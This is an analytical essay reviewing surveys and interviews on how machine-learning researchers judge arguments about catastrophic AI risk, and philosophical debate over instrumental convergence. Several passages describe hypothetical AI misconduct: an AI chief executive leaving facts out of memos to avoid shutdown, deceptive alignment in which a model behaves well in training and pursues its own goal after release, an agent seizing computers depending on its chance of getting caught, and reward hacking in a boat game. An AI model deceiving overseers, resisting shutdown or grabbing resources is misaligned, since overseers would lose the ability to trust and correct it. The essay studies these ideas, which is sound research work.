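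These are worst cases and don't prove that the correlation is an accident. Perhaps the seven safety researchers are worried because they know the arguments. But the knowledge explanation is interesting mainly for what it implies about the other 104, which is that engineers and academics who learn about instrumental convergence tend to become less dismissive. If the correlation disappears when the safety researchers are left out, the survey has shown only that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and take its subject seriously.

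Anyone who had each person's ratings and group could settle this in a few minutes. Field points readers to his questionnaire and to an online collection of correlation plots, but these are not enough to do this.

### Agreement about drives, disagreement about danger

The three groups gave similar ratings to the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, but they differed widely on whether the risks are overstated. The statement is close to instrumental convergence in everyday language. If sceptics were sceptical because they didn't know that idea, they should have rejected the statement much more often than safety researchers did.

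| Statement | Average of the safety group | Averages of the other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 and 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 and 3.57 |

The gap on emergent drives is about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and the gap on overstated risks is between 1.7 and 2 points. Because the safety group is so small, each gap has a margin of error of around 0.85 points. The groups could therefore agree about emergent drives, or the safety researchers could be more than a point higher. On overstated risks, even a 1.7-point gap would be about 0.85 points at the bottom of its range.

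Across the whole sample, 51% agreed that such drives will emerge, even though 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents accepted something like the idea without knowing the term.

This suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether people could stop an AI system that had developed its own drives. In the data-centre example, a sceptical engineer might accept that the system would come to prefer staying on, and still expect the people in charge to notice and switch it off. Consistent with this, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight thought people can always turn AI off. If knowledge explains part of the gap, it may be knowledge of why control could fail rather than of why an AI system would have drives. Familiarity made a bigger difference to the question about switching AI off (26 points)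 than to the question about whether AI will have its own goals (12 points). This is suggestive, but with about 25 people in each knowledgeable group, the true differences could easily be the same size.

The similar average ratings of emergent drives could also reflect different beliefs. A safety researcher may rate the statement lower because of the word "spontaneously", while an engineer may agree with it but be thinking of a trivial kind of self-preservation, such as a program that restarts after a crash.

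The other reading is that respondents may have had different risks in mind when they judged whether catastrophic risks are "overstated". Field asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI, and said the real danger is slow structural harm, such as inequality or the loss of a common view of the world. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically than about an evil AI. If they took "catastrophic risks" to mean loss of control, either could agree that these are overstated and still be very worried about structural harm or misuse. The safety group may have read the phrase more broadly, or thought of different people as overstating the risks.

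A larger group of AI researchers also seems less willing to accept the premise about drives than Field's respondents. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 people how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. Attaining power is a stronger claim than self-preservation, and the question sets a date, which Field's statement does not. Still, it is too early to say that AI researchers in general accept instrumental convergence and doubt only the consequences.

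### The reading experiment

An experiment can show whether learning an argument changes people's minds, which a correlation can't. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a control. The texts included an excerpt about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of AI risk by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an article from the mainstream media. Respondents rated the statements about AI risk before and after reading, and said how plausible and convincing they found the text.

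Participants liked Russell's excerpt best. After reading, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned. However, none of the texts had a statistically significant effect, and even very different texts led to similar responses.

Field sees this as a sign of "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". He suggests that people may become defensive and find it hard to change their minds. Some of the comments he prints support his view, because the readers reject the type of evidence and not just a particular claim. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another argued that nobody with a scientific mind would extrapolate from a graph in this way, since the trend might level off. More text of the same type would probably not persuade either reader, which fits the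 framing explanation better than the knowledge explanation.

The experiment was too small to support a conclusion about worldviews, though. With 87 people and four texts, about 22 people read each one. If one text closed a quarter of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else on whether the risks are overstated, the shift would be nearly half a point, a large effect for a few minutes of reading. If individual changes typically vary by 0.7 points, a comparison with the control text would detect that shift only about 60% of the time, and a shift of 0.3 points less than a third of the time.

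The texts also took less than five minutes to read, whereas safety researchers have usually spent years with the literature. Someone who knows instrumental convergence well has probably seen the standard objections to it and the replies. A short excerpt can introduce a conclusion but can answer few of an engineer's doubts. Opinion on one of the statements also couldn't rise much, because 77% of respondents already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned. And the 24 people who dropped out may have included those who found the whole subject silly, whose reactions mattered most to the experiment.

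Field's two main conclusions are hard to reconcile. He attributes scepticism mainly to unfamiliarity with the arguments, but he also concludes that sceptics' worldviews are so robust that the arguments have no effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading the arguments should change some minds. He could reasonably reply that five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with them, but then the experiment did not test whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism.

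### Evidence since the survey

No direct replication of Field's survey seems to have appeared. The closest large study is the 2023 survey of AI authors, in which Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The researchers had a reason to expect lower estimates from this group, since people unused to thinking about rare events often give probabilities that are far too high.

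This result improves on Field's because it concerns probabilities rather than agreement, and because a handful of safety specialists are unlikely to have produced it in a sample of 2,778. But having thought about AI risk doesn't mean knowing the arguments about it, since a researcher could think about it for years without reading any alignment theory. The causal direction is also even less clear than in Field's survey, because people think more about things that frighten them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues have made their anonymised data public, so other researchers can check how the estimates vary with the amount of thought.

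Kestin and Soares (2026) found almost the opposite in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

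About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after it. Prior exposure to the arguments did not correlate significantly with their initial estimates of risk. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event, and the increase was largest among people who had known the least beforehand.

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
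|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before.) By the end of the evening, people with less prior exposure gave higher estimates of risk than those with more (rank correlation ρ = −.25). If Kestin and Soares had surveyed the audience only afterwards, their result would have been the reverse of Field's.

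The two studies can both be right. Field recruited people with machine-learning training, while people at the Harvard event had chosen to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Informed sceptics had little reason to come, and the newcomers who did come were probably more worried than most. Their median estimate before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a nearly identical question in 2023. A link between exposure and concern could easily be absent in an audience like that even if it existed among the general public. With only 89 people, the Harvard study also had about a 40% chance of missing a correlation as weak as Field's.

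The changes during the event are more relevant to the knowledge explanation, because they suggest that arguments can move people who haven't heard them before. An hour with a speaker who answers questions may simply do more than five minutes with a text. But there are several other explanations for the changes:

- There was no control group, so nobody knows how estimates would have changed after an hour on another topic or with a speaker who was sceptical of AI risk.
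- People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.
- The question about prior exposure came only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known little before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.
- Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted beyond the evening.

Soares is also the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he had an interest in the outcome. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers, so it is unclear whether an engineer who works on AI every day would have reacted the same way. The downward shift among self-described experts comes from two people, too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

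Field's own follow-up used a different method and covered a different subject. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could automate AI research. They did not test the participants' knowledge of safety concepts, so the interviews can't confirm or refute the correlation. But the interviews do suggest how researchers become familiar with failure scenarios.

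All the participants at frontier AI companies had engaged with scenarios of AI improving itself, and they said colleagues discussed the subject regularly. One described leaders who raised such worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given the scenarios little thought. One participant said bringing up an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If this contrast is typical, knowing safety concepts depends partly on where a person works. A correlation between knowledge and concern could then reflect other differences between the two workplaces, including who chooses to work there.

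One researcher who had worked at a frontier company gave another reason for the difference. He said people inside the companies had seen for themselves how fast AI progressed and how often the arguments against further progress "just turned out to be false". More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. The two sides were arguing about what people learn from working at an AI company, which a survey about eight textbook concepts can't measure.

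## What machine-learning researchers say when the arguments are put to them

An interviewer can reply to objections, unlike the short texts in Field's experiment. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, spent 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 AI researchers, explaining two arguments for worrying about advanced AI and asking for their opinions. More than half accepted each argument at some point in the conversation, but many of the same people also rejected it.

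Gates found 92 of the 97 interviewees through papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Few people accepted, so only the invitations can have been random, although the project's website, *Interviews*, describes the 92 as randomly selected. Gates recalled that usually under 5% responded, which would mean more than 1,800 invitations, and thought the sample leaned towards friendly people who had time to talk or wanted the payment. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so people who disliked that subject had little reason to refuse.

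The interviewees were mostly young academics. Their median age was about 30, 38 of them were PhD students, and only 28 worked in industry. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment, but Gates says in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post from May 2022, that the five recommended researchers had thought about alignment "uncommonly much".

### Two arguments about an AI chief executive

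Gates explained both arguments with an imaginary AI system that runs a company. In the first, the alignment argument, the owner tells the system to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a mathematical objective. According to this argument, a very capable system will therefore optimise something other than what its designers meant, with dangerous results.

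The second argument, from instrumental incentives, applies instrumental convergence to the same system:

1. People must approve the system's big plans, and they want a one-page memo about each.
2. The system notices that some facts lead people to reject a plan and shut it down.
3. A page can't hold everything, so it has to leave something out anyway.
4. Leaving out those facts makes approval more likely, and therefore profit too.

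Nobody gave the system a wish to survive. Avoiding shutdown simply helps it to make money.

The following year, Maheen Shermohammed and Gates published *analyze transcripts*, a statistical analysis of the answers. They counted people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point, even if they also called it invalid. By this rule, 55 of the 95 people who gave an answer (58%) accepted the alignment argument, and 55 of 91 (60%) accepted the one about instrumental incentives.

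Both majorities would become minorities under a stricter rule that counted people as accepting an argument only if they never called it invalid. For the alignment argument, 58 people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. The stricter rule would put acceptance at no more than 37 of 95, or 39%. For instrumental incentives, it would be at most 44%. The lenient rule also favours the arguments because Gates answered some doubts on the spot, which gave sceptics more than one chance to concede something.

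The labels are rough. One person, who was not the interviewer, assigned most of them, and Gates made only occasional corrections. Some answers are also hard to reduce to one word. In *Interview with cvgig*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist agreed completely with the alignment argument, but mainly because a society or company could never settle on what the objective should be. The neuroscientist's answer about instrumental incentives could reasonably be labelled agreement or disagreement. They said it depended on the objective, called it ridiculous to have an AI chief executive maximise profit instead of happiness, and added that simple objectives cause pathological behaviour in large, complex systems.

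Shermohammed and Gates also combined the two answers for the 90 people who had answers to both questions, counting them as accepting only if they accepted both arguments. Of the 68 academics in this group, 44% accepted both.

The combined measure is at best a rough guide to how seriously someone takes AI risk, because the answers to its two questions barely correlate. The analysis lists every correlation between the main variables with a p-value below .1, and this pair is not on the list. With 90 people, the correlation must therefore be weaker than about .17. Shermohammed and Gates expect the combined measure to be more stable than either answer alone, but that would be right only if both questions were noisy measures of one attitude, in which case the answers should correlate. The weak correlation means that either the questions measure different things or the labels are very noisy.

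### Vision, language, reinforcement learning and theory

Shermohammed and Gates classified the interviewees by subfield twice, once from their own descriptions of their work and once from their websites and Google Scholar profiles. They trust the second version more. A person could belong to several subfields.

| Subfield (from profiles) | People | Accepted alignment argument | Accepted instrumental incentives |
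|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 9 | 88% | 78% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 82% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 70% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 65% | 68% |
| Robotics | 8 | 62% | 50% |
| Optimization | 13 | 62% | 54% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 58% | 58% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 50% | 56% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 44% | 56% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 43% | 53% |
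| Language processing | 11 | 42% | 55% |
| Computing | 6 | 33% | 67% |

(The group sizes are for instrumental incentives. In some subfields they differ by one or two for the alignment argument.)

The best-supported difference concerns near-term safety, a broad category that includes privacy, security, fairness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Of the 17 researchers in this category, 14 accepted the alignment argument, compared with 41 of the other 78 (ρ = .23, p = .024). No other subfield in the table had a statistically significant correlation with either argument (p < .05). But with 12 subfields and two arguments, there were 24 tests, and chance alone would produce about one such result. The category also includes people who work on the long-term safety of advanced AI. Two interviewees described their field that way, and both accepted both arguments. If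 both are among the 17, leaving them out would raise the p-value to about .05.

The gap between reinforcement-learning and computer-vision researchers is weaker evidence that background matters. Reinforcement-learning researchers train systems to earn rewards by acting, and many know of systems that earned the reward in a way nobody wanted. Vision researchers mostly train systems to recognise things in images. This difference could explain why 70% of the first group and 43% of the second accepted the alignment argument. However, with about 20 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The explanation also predicts a large gap on the instrumental incentives argument, which is about systems that act and plan, but that gap is only five points.

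The percentages for the smallest groups mean very little. The computing group had only six people, of whom two accepted the alignment argument and four accepted the instrumental incentives argument. The results also depend on how researchers are classified. Among deep-learning researchers, 65% accepted the alignment argument when they were identified using Google Scholar and websites, but only 45% did when they identified themselves.

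Shermohammed and Gates warn that they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The version based on self-descriptions has more than 360 correlations between the interviewees' backgrounds and their answers. Of these, 17 have a p-value below .05, and chance would produce about 18. The strongest correlation is with university rank rather than subfield. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (ρ = −.37, p = .002, negative because the best university has rank 1). With this many correlations, there is roughly an even chance of finding one this strong by luck.

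Sector made little difference. Academics were slightly more likely than industry researchers to accept both arguments, but the margins of error overlapped heavily.

### The researchers' objections

Many interviewees thought general AI was too distant to worry about. Of the 97, 73 said at some point that it would arrive, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Thirty people said at some point that it would never happen. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* said that, in their experience of research, every small advance takes a great deal of work, and that progress could stall at any of the steps still needed. Progress may look exponential now and still level off later, because curves that level off can also look exponential at the start. The neuroscientist would work on long-term risks only if the next few years brought strong evidence that such systems were close.

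Both arguments are about what would happen if such systems existed, so how far off the systems are is not an objection to either. Yet interviewees who expected general AI to arrive were more likely to call the arguments valid (ρ = .28 for alignment and .27 for instrumental incentives). Some may have taken "valid" to mean "worth worrying about", rather than the philosopher's sense that the conclusion follows from the premises. Or doubts about the technology may have made them sceptical of everything Gates said about it.

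A second objection was that AI systems don't have stable goals. One interviewee pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, behaves like a crowd of personalities because it learned to continue text by a vast number of authors. On this view, a personality that wanted to do harm would struggle to carry out a plan, because another might take over at any moment. In the comments on Gates's post of the transcripts, one reader replied that incoherence also makes a system less useful, so developers will remove it. Another argued that a short prompt is enough to hold a model to one personality, and that many personalities in the same situation would do much the same thing. The objection described GPT-3 fairly, but whether it applies to a system trained to run a company depends on what that training rewards.

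The most common objections to instrumental incentives were that nobody would design the loss function (the formula that scores a system's errors during training) in a way that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AI systems would oversee the system. The first objection is natural for engineers, who can change the loss function and retrain a model that misbehaves. But the memo story doesn't require anyone to write a bad line into the formula. The designers could penalise hiding important information, but they would then have to define "important", which is the difficulty the alignment argument starts from. Anyone who accepts the alignment argument should therefore find this objection weak. The low correlation between the two answers suggests that few interviewees made the connection.

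Confidence in oversight often rests on the belief that people will stay in charge. Michael Littman, a reinforcement-learning researcher who agreed to be named in the interview Gates published, said on a podcast from the Canadian AI institute Amii (2025), "Programs are not in charge, they're programs."

David Duvenaud, who also agreed to publication, gave a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on a cunning machine. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he told Gates that people may realise that opaque systems they can't trust are making most of society's decisions and still be unable to stop them, even with a working off switch, because turning everything off would be economically devastating. That is closer to a structural scenario than to the memo story.

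Others expected testing to catch the problem before release. *Interviews* lists this among the common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument, along with the beliefs that normal AI development will solve the problem, that people have alignment problems too and that alignment need not be perfect. Machine-learning researchers routinely find and fix faults by trial and error. In a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) described a system that learned to play a boat-racing game in which its designers rewarded it for points, and it went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. A failure like that is obvious and harmless, and the designers can try again.

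Gates replied that developers might get only one attempt with a system that has an incentive to avoid shutdown. This is true only if the system is also capable enough to hide a fault or resist correction, and if developers have not already caught the same fault in a weaker version. People who trust testing and people who don't seem to disagree mainly about whether these conditions would hold, and a yes-or-no label for the whole argument doesn't capture that disagreement.

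Experience with testing does not always make researchers confident. The neuroscientist kept returning to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network give bizarre answers. A network can pass the usual tests and still fail this way, which made the neuroscientist worry that such systems "are not really doing what we think they're doing".

Some interviewees thought other dangers were more important, rather than rejecting the arguments outright. The analysts recorded further discussion for 29 people, of whom 17 said misuse was the bigger problem and 11 said AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The neuroscientist mentioned surveillance and automated military targeting, and thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was more likely to cause social collapse.

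Some evidence suggests that the researchers also wanted a different kind of argument. Some who were not interested in alignment research said they would need to see examples of the risks in current systems. Field reports that Gates found machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to more philosophical writing. This supports the framing explanation, though researchers might prefer technical material and still not be persuaded by it.

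### What a lasting effect on beliefs can show

In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers some yes-or-no questions. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work. Only four people didn't reply, so a higher response rate among the persuaded can't explain these results.

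However, respondents were not asked which way their beliefs had changed. A researcher who had thought of a better objection to the argument could truthfully answer yes. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to read "lasting effect" as "became convinced". Of 19 people who had said at the end of the interview that they had not changed their minds, 37% later reported a lasting effect.

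There was also no control group, and AI advanced between the interview and the email. DALL-E 2, which makes images from descriptions, and Gato, a single model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, appeared in that period. A chart in the Gates talk from June shows that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for a weak form of general AI sharply closer in April and May. Some researchers might have changed their views that spring even without the interview.

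Gates also favoured the arguments, and mentioned being part of the alignment community when the neuroscientist asked after the interview what it was for. In the post that accompanied the first *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suspected that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affects openness separately from how persuasive the arguments are, and thought that friendliness and a Stanford position had probably helped. Gates then emailed interviewees to ask whether the conversation had mattered, and it would be natural for them to give a kind answer.

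Gates skipped some questions when interviewees seemed unreceptive, to avoid frustrating them, and this can create spurious differences between groups. For example, Gates was much less likely to ask interviewees whether they would work on alignment if they did not accept the alignment argument. Across the whole sample, 21% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among people with an answer to both questions, the figures were 32% and 31%.

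Other results test the knowledge explanation more directly. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Combined with the overall share who had heard of it, this implies that roughly 53% of the newcomers accepted the argument, compared with about 64% of the rest. A gap this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. A few minutes of explanation brought newcomers most of the way to the acceptance rate of people who had already heard of the field, unless the newcomers would have agreed without the explanation.

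This suggests a limit to the knowledge explanation, even though it may seem to support it. If so many researchers accept the argument on first hearing, ignorance of it can't be the only reason they don't worry. The neuroscientist accepted it completely and still regarded the problem as "something to get to eventually".

The people who took new action at work better support Kestin and Soares's finding that newcomers moved most, because almost none of the 12 had heard of alignment before (ρ = −.24, p = .03). However, none of them had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, and none of the 11 people who had expressed interest and answered the email reported doing anything new. With so few people, it is hard to tell whether these patterns are real or due to chance.

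### Interviews since 2022

The objection about distance is probably the most dated. Gates finished the interviews about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Field notes that the release significantly changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. Nobody seems to have put the same two arguments to a comparable group since, so the share of machine-learning researchers who would accept them now is unknown.

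In the closest later study, Field, Douglas and Krueger's 2025 interviews, people at frontier companies had engaged far more than academics with scenarios in which AI improves itself. Gates had found almost no difference between academia and industry. The two studies covered different scenarios and different groups, so they don't show that a gap has opened since 2022. Half of Gates's 28 industry researchers worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees, a very different population from the staff of a frontier AI company.

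Other interviews are even less comparable. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, in which the interviewer deliberately avoided the details of particular arguments. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed people in Silicon Valley's AI circles off the record. Qureshi, introducing a podcast with her, writes that some researchers think their technology might kill everyone and build it anyway. The remark has no stated sample, so it can't show how common this is, but it illustrates that a researcher's choice of work is poor evidence of which failure scenarios they find plausible.

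Littman and Duvenaud, the two named interviewees, have continued in the directions they were already taking. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman told the blogger jefftk that machines as intelligent as people were probably possible but very far off, and that he did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable. Eight years later he was still telling audiences that AI is less scary than they think.

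Duvenaud was already worried about runaway AI when Gates interviewed him, and described himself as a "hanger-on" in the AI safety world. According to his CV, he joined Anthropic in June 2023 and led a team that designed alignment evaluations until October 2024. A survey of AI companies during that time would have counted him as a worried industry researcher, although he had been just as worried when he was working as an academic.

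## How philosophers and alignment theorists judge failure scenarios

Alignment theorists and many philosophers will take a failure scenario seriously if a good argument leads to it from plausible premises about very capable AI systems. Unlike some of the machine-learning researchers Gates interviewed, they don't ask for examples from current systems. Christiano applies an extreme version of this standard when he rules out a training method because of one consistent story about how it could fail.

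An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a valid argument from doubtful premises gives little reason to believe its conclusion. Even small doubts about each premise can make a scenario unlikely. If a scenario depends on five premises, and a philosopher gives each an 80% chance of being true assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Several philosophers thoroughly familiar with the best-known argument for loss-of-control scenarios have rejected it because they think one of its steps fails.

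### The engineering and philosophy approaches

Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (2022) contrasts two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning. People who take what he calls the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor ones they expect to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems. They are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories.

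Both approaches suggest that AI systems with the wrong objectives will become a bigger problem, but for different reasons. An engineer may believe this because of Facebook's recommender system, and a philosopher because of the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They are more likely to disagree about self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions, which engineers treat as an important safety problem. People on the Philosophy side may expect more training data to fix it. They worry more about tasks for which people couldn't provide the right data even in principle.

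According to Steinhardt, strong supporters of Engineering tend to see Philosophy as "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while strong supporters of Philosophy think most engineering work at best does nothing for long-term safety. He puts the median machine-learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%, an impression he formed after working in the field since 2011. His estimate is probably too low, because more than half of Gates's interviewees accepted each of two fairly philosophical arguments at some point in the conversation.

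The best case for Philosophy comes from the history of engineering. Machine-learning systems have changed in kind, not just in degree, as they grew, so researchers should expect future systems to have properties that current ones don't show. Thought experiments are one way to guess what these might be. In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022), Steinhardt compares this to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi built in Chicago. Someone who knew only how the first 56 layers behaved would have had no reason to fear the 57th. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with one more and nobody controlling it, it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby.

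But the reactor also shows what Engineering offers. Fermi knew where the threshold was because he had measurements as well as a theory, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. He could not have worked out from a thought experiment about "a lot of uranium" whether to stop at 57 layers or 5,000. Steinhardt also argues that findings about current systems often hold for later, different ones. Researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013, and in 2022 the problem still affected every neural network he knew of, even though people had changed how they built and trained the networks.

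The typical error in the Engineering approach is to treat the limits of current systems as permanent, while in the Philosophy approach it is to reason about a perfect optimiser and ignore most of what people know about neural networks. Early thought experiments, for example, often involved a single AI system far more powerful than any other technology, whereas Steinhardt thought many systems with a continuous range of abilities were more likely.

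In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt also gives thought experiments 2 points out of 10.7, or about 19%, compared with 4 for current machine learning and 3 for complex systems such as ecosystems and economies. A reply under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, apparently also by him, describes the usual mix in machine learning as 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommends something closer to 50/50. The two recommended weights differ and neither comes from a calculation, but in both places he gives abstract argument several times the weight he thinks his colleagues give it.

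### Judging a story about deception

Steinhardt has also described how he judged one loss-of-control scenario, **deceptive alignment**, in which a model behaves well during training and badly afterwards. The story in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* goes roughly as follows:

1. A model in training has a goal that differs from what its developers reward, and it can plan far ahead.
2. If the model pursued its own goal now, training would change it, and later versions would pursue that goal less.
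3. If it does exactly what the developers reward, training leaves it as it is.
4. Training stops once the developers release the model, which can then pursue its own goal.

Steinhardt first thought this scenario was "pretty crazy and implausible". He realised this was because it relies on abilities that machine-learning systems were bad at in 2022, such as long-term planning and understanding their own training. Since larger systems can acquire abilities that nobody designed, he decided to give this objection less weight.

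Other doubts remained. A model that shares the developers' goal would perform as well in training as a deceptive one, so good performance doesn't favour deception. By the time a model can make long-term plans, it will probably already have a good idea of what the developers want. Most agents, including people, don't maximise any single quantity. Finally, complex stories about the future are almost always wrong.

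He concluded that the story is not very likely as written, but that something similar could still happen, because none of his doubts shows that training will produce the right goal. Two people could accept this analysis and still disagree about whether the scenario is plausible. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive versions of the story, each with a 3% chance. Someone who considers only one version will find it far-fetched, while someone who adds them up will get 30%. Adding them up can mislead, though, because it is easy to invent more versions without evidence for any of them.

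One commenter under the post found the argument "roughly plausible" but not very convincing, because it was so abstract and didn't show that training was likely to produce deception. This fits the framing explanation well, since the commenter could not point to an outright mistake and still wanted evidence of another kind. Steinhardt used the story to choose what to study. It made him more interested in whether larger models behave worse in unfamiliar situations, although the evidence at the time suggested that they behave better.

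### The argument for instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in 2008, and Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, explains it with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. With the steps written out, the argument is roughly this:

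1. An agent can be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.) Sia might want to calculate the digits of π or put the Nike logo on the moon.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, Sia would be more likely to succeed if it survived, kept the same goals, became more intelligent, developed better technology and had more resources.
3. Sia will therefore probably pursue these things, whatever its final goal is.
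4. People might get in Sia's way, and they are also made of matter that it could use.
5. Unless someone has carefully designed its goals, Sia will therefore probably be a threat to humanity's existence.

Bostrom takes this as a reason to think an existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Gallow points out that Bostrom hedges most of his claims and never formulates the argument carefully.

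Gallow thinks the argument fails even though he grants two assumptions that other critics might attack. The first is that Sia has desires at all, although people have built plenty of useful technology that has none. The second is that its desires are unpredictable, although a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want anything else.

### Useful to have but not worth pursuing

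Gallow objects to the assumption that an agent will probably pursue whatever would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and might fail. Whether an agent should make such an attempt depends on how its drawbacks and risks compare with the alternatives. If an agent called Sia has the sole goal of bringing someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, better technology might be useful to have, but developing it would delay the milk.

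As an example with invented numbers, suppose Sia has a 90% chance of achieving its goal with the resources it already has, and a 95% chance if it takes control of a rival's computers. If it tries to take them, there is a 10% chance that people will notice and shut it down for good. Trying therefore gives it a 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86% chance of success, which is less than 90%, so it should leave the computers alone, even though having them would help.

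Some people replied to Gallow in conversation that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller downsides than a person does. In the example, if the risk of discovery falls from 10% to 1%, Sia's chance of success when it tries to take the computers rises to 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94%, so it should try.

Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want. Assuming that costs are low for Sia therefore means assuming something about its desires, which, according to the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer from its intelligence. This is a good answer if the cost is a delay, since a very intelligent agent might hate delay more than anything else. It is less convincing if the main cost is the risk of failure, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed at most things it tries, whatever it wants. The change from 86% to 94% depends only on how likely Sia is to get caught.

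The reply therefore makes it plausible that a very capable system would take useful resources when doing so is quick and safe. But Bostrom's full conclusion also requires Sia to keep judging that more resources are worth the effort until little is left for people.

### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow says his main case does not depend on this exchange. He calculates how likely Sia is to choose an act if its desires are random. In his model, D(W) measures how well a possible world W satisfies Sia's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability Sia gives to W on the supposition that it does A. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

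*expected utility of A = sum over all worlds W of D(W) × P_A(W)*

Sia's desires are random: no world is expected to satisfy them better than another, high and low values are equally likely, and you can't infer how much Sia likes one world from how much it likes others. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. So no act can have more than a 50% chance of being Sia's favourite, because a favourite has to beat every alternative and has at best an even chance against any one of them.

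Some acts are still more likely than others. If desires follow a bell curve, an act with a certain outcome will often be either very good or very bad by Sia's standards. An act with many possible outcomes tends to be middling, because likes and dislikes average out. Its expected utility has a spread proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. For three acts that lead to different worlds, the calculation gives:

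| Possible outcomes of the act | Relative spread | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| One, certain | 1.00 | 38% |
| Two, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
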